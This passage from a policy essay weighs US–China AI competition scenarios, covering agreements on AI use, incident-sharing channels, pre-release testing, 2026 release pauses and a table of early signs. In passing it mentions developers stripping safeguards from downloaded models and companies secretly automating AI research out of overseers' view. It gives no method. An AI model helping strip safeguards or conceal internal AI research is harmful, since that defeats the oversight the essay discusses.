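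When use is the prize, an agreement would have to cover release and use rather than training. It would set minimum security standards for agents and require tests before anyone publishes a model's parameters. It would also keep AI from making the final decision in weapons, power grids and other critical systems.

#### Cooperating on use

After a wave of such attacks, the two governments agree to tell each other about serious AI incidents within days, with enough technical detail for the other side to repair its own systems. Companies in both countries give outside testers and defenders access to a model before publishing its parameters. Suppliers promise to notify foreign customers before cutting them off. The countries still compete to sell AI and to put it into their factories.

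Most people gain in this ending, including people in countries that build no AI, though countries that adopt AI faster gain more. Either government could use the tests to keep out the other's products, and buyers might suspect this even when the tests were run honestly. The agreement also doesn't stop governments from selling AI for surveillance, as China does in RAND's *Authoritarian Advantage*.

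The agreement's biggest gap is at the frontier, because a country could keep all these promises while one of its companies secretly automated AI research. The scenario would then end as the race to the frontier does. So the joint article's last point, that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion, matters even to people who don't expect one. An agreement on use would need at least a duty to report what models companies run internally and how much of their AI research the models do.

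### Whether a shared prize makes cooperation easier

In the earlier two-country game, care became the better choice once second place was valuable enough. By the same reasoning, an agreement should be easier to reach in a race for use, because neither country loses much by keeping it or gains much by cheating.

But an agreement on use is harder to enforce than one on training, because inspectors would have to watch millions of firms instead of a limited number of large data centres. Many of those firms could run a downloaded model without telling anyone. Governments could concentrate on the much smaller number of companies that publish capable models, run agent platforms or rent out computing power. That would miss developers who remove a model's safeguards at home, so models have to be tested before release.

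The events of autumn 2026 are only a weak test of the hopeful claim. In September, after Xi's visit to Washington, Axios reported that the United States had announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, with the next exchange due by November. An incident channel is the kind of agreement one would expect in a race for use, because it limits shared harm without requiring either side to slow down. But Trump accepted it while still describing a race with a single winner, and Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 while they were racing to the Moon. Rivals can apparently agree to such channels whatever they think the prize is. A stronger test would be whether either country accepts a limit that requires it to give something up.

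Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.ai each acted on their own in the pauses of 2026. Z.ai's delay is the best evidence for the hopeful claim, because the users it competes for could have chosen another free Chinese model while they waited. The company apparently judged that caution was worth two weeks of lost downloads. But the delay isn't evidence that countries will cooperate, and it didn't stop people from getting a version without safeguards soon afterwards.

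### Early signs

| Early sign | Ending it points to |
|---|---|
| Companies keep their best models for their own research for longer, while Epoch's index rises much faster than 14 points a year | Racing to the frontier |
| A government moves chips from several companies to one, or refuses an offer of a pause because it is ahead | Racing to the frontier |
| Washington and Beijing admit each other's inspectors to large data centres, or register their advanced chips with each other | Cooperating at the frontier |
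| Officials report how many agents are in use but not how often they fail | Racing for use |
| Banks, ports or armed forces drop human approval and say that their rivals already have | Racing for use |
| Suppliers cut off foreign customers at short notice, and the customers switch to open-weight models | Racing for use |
| Developers in both countries wait for outside tests before they publish parameters, and the governments exchange incident reports | Cooperating on use |

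A delayed release is an ambiguous sign, because the company may be making its model safer or may be using it privately to get further ahead. Outsiders could tell the difference by asking whether the company's own researchers stopped using the model too.

Fast economic growth is also hard to interpret. In RAND's *Corked Bottle*, each government watches for scientific breakthroughs and sudden growth in the other country as signs that it has secretly broken the treaty. A country that used the permitted AI well would show the same signs. To tell the two cases apart, inspectors would need to know what the chips were computing, which satellite pictures of data centres can't show.
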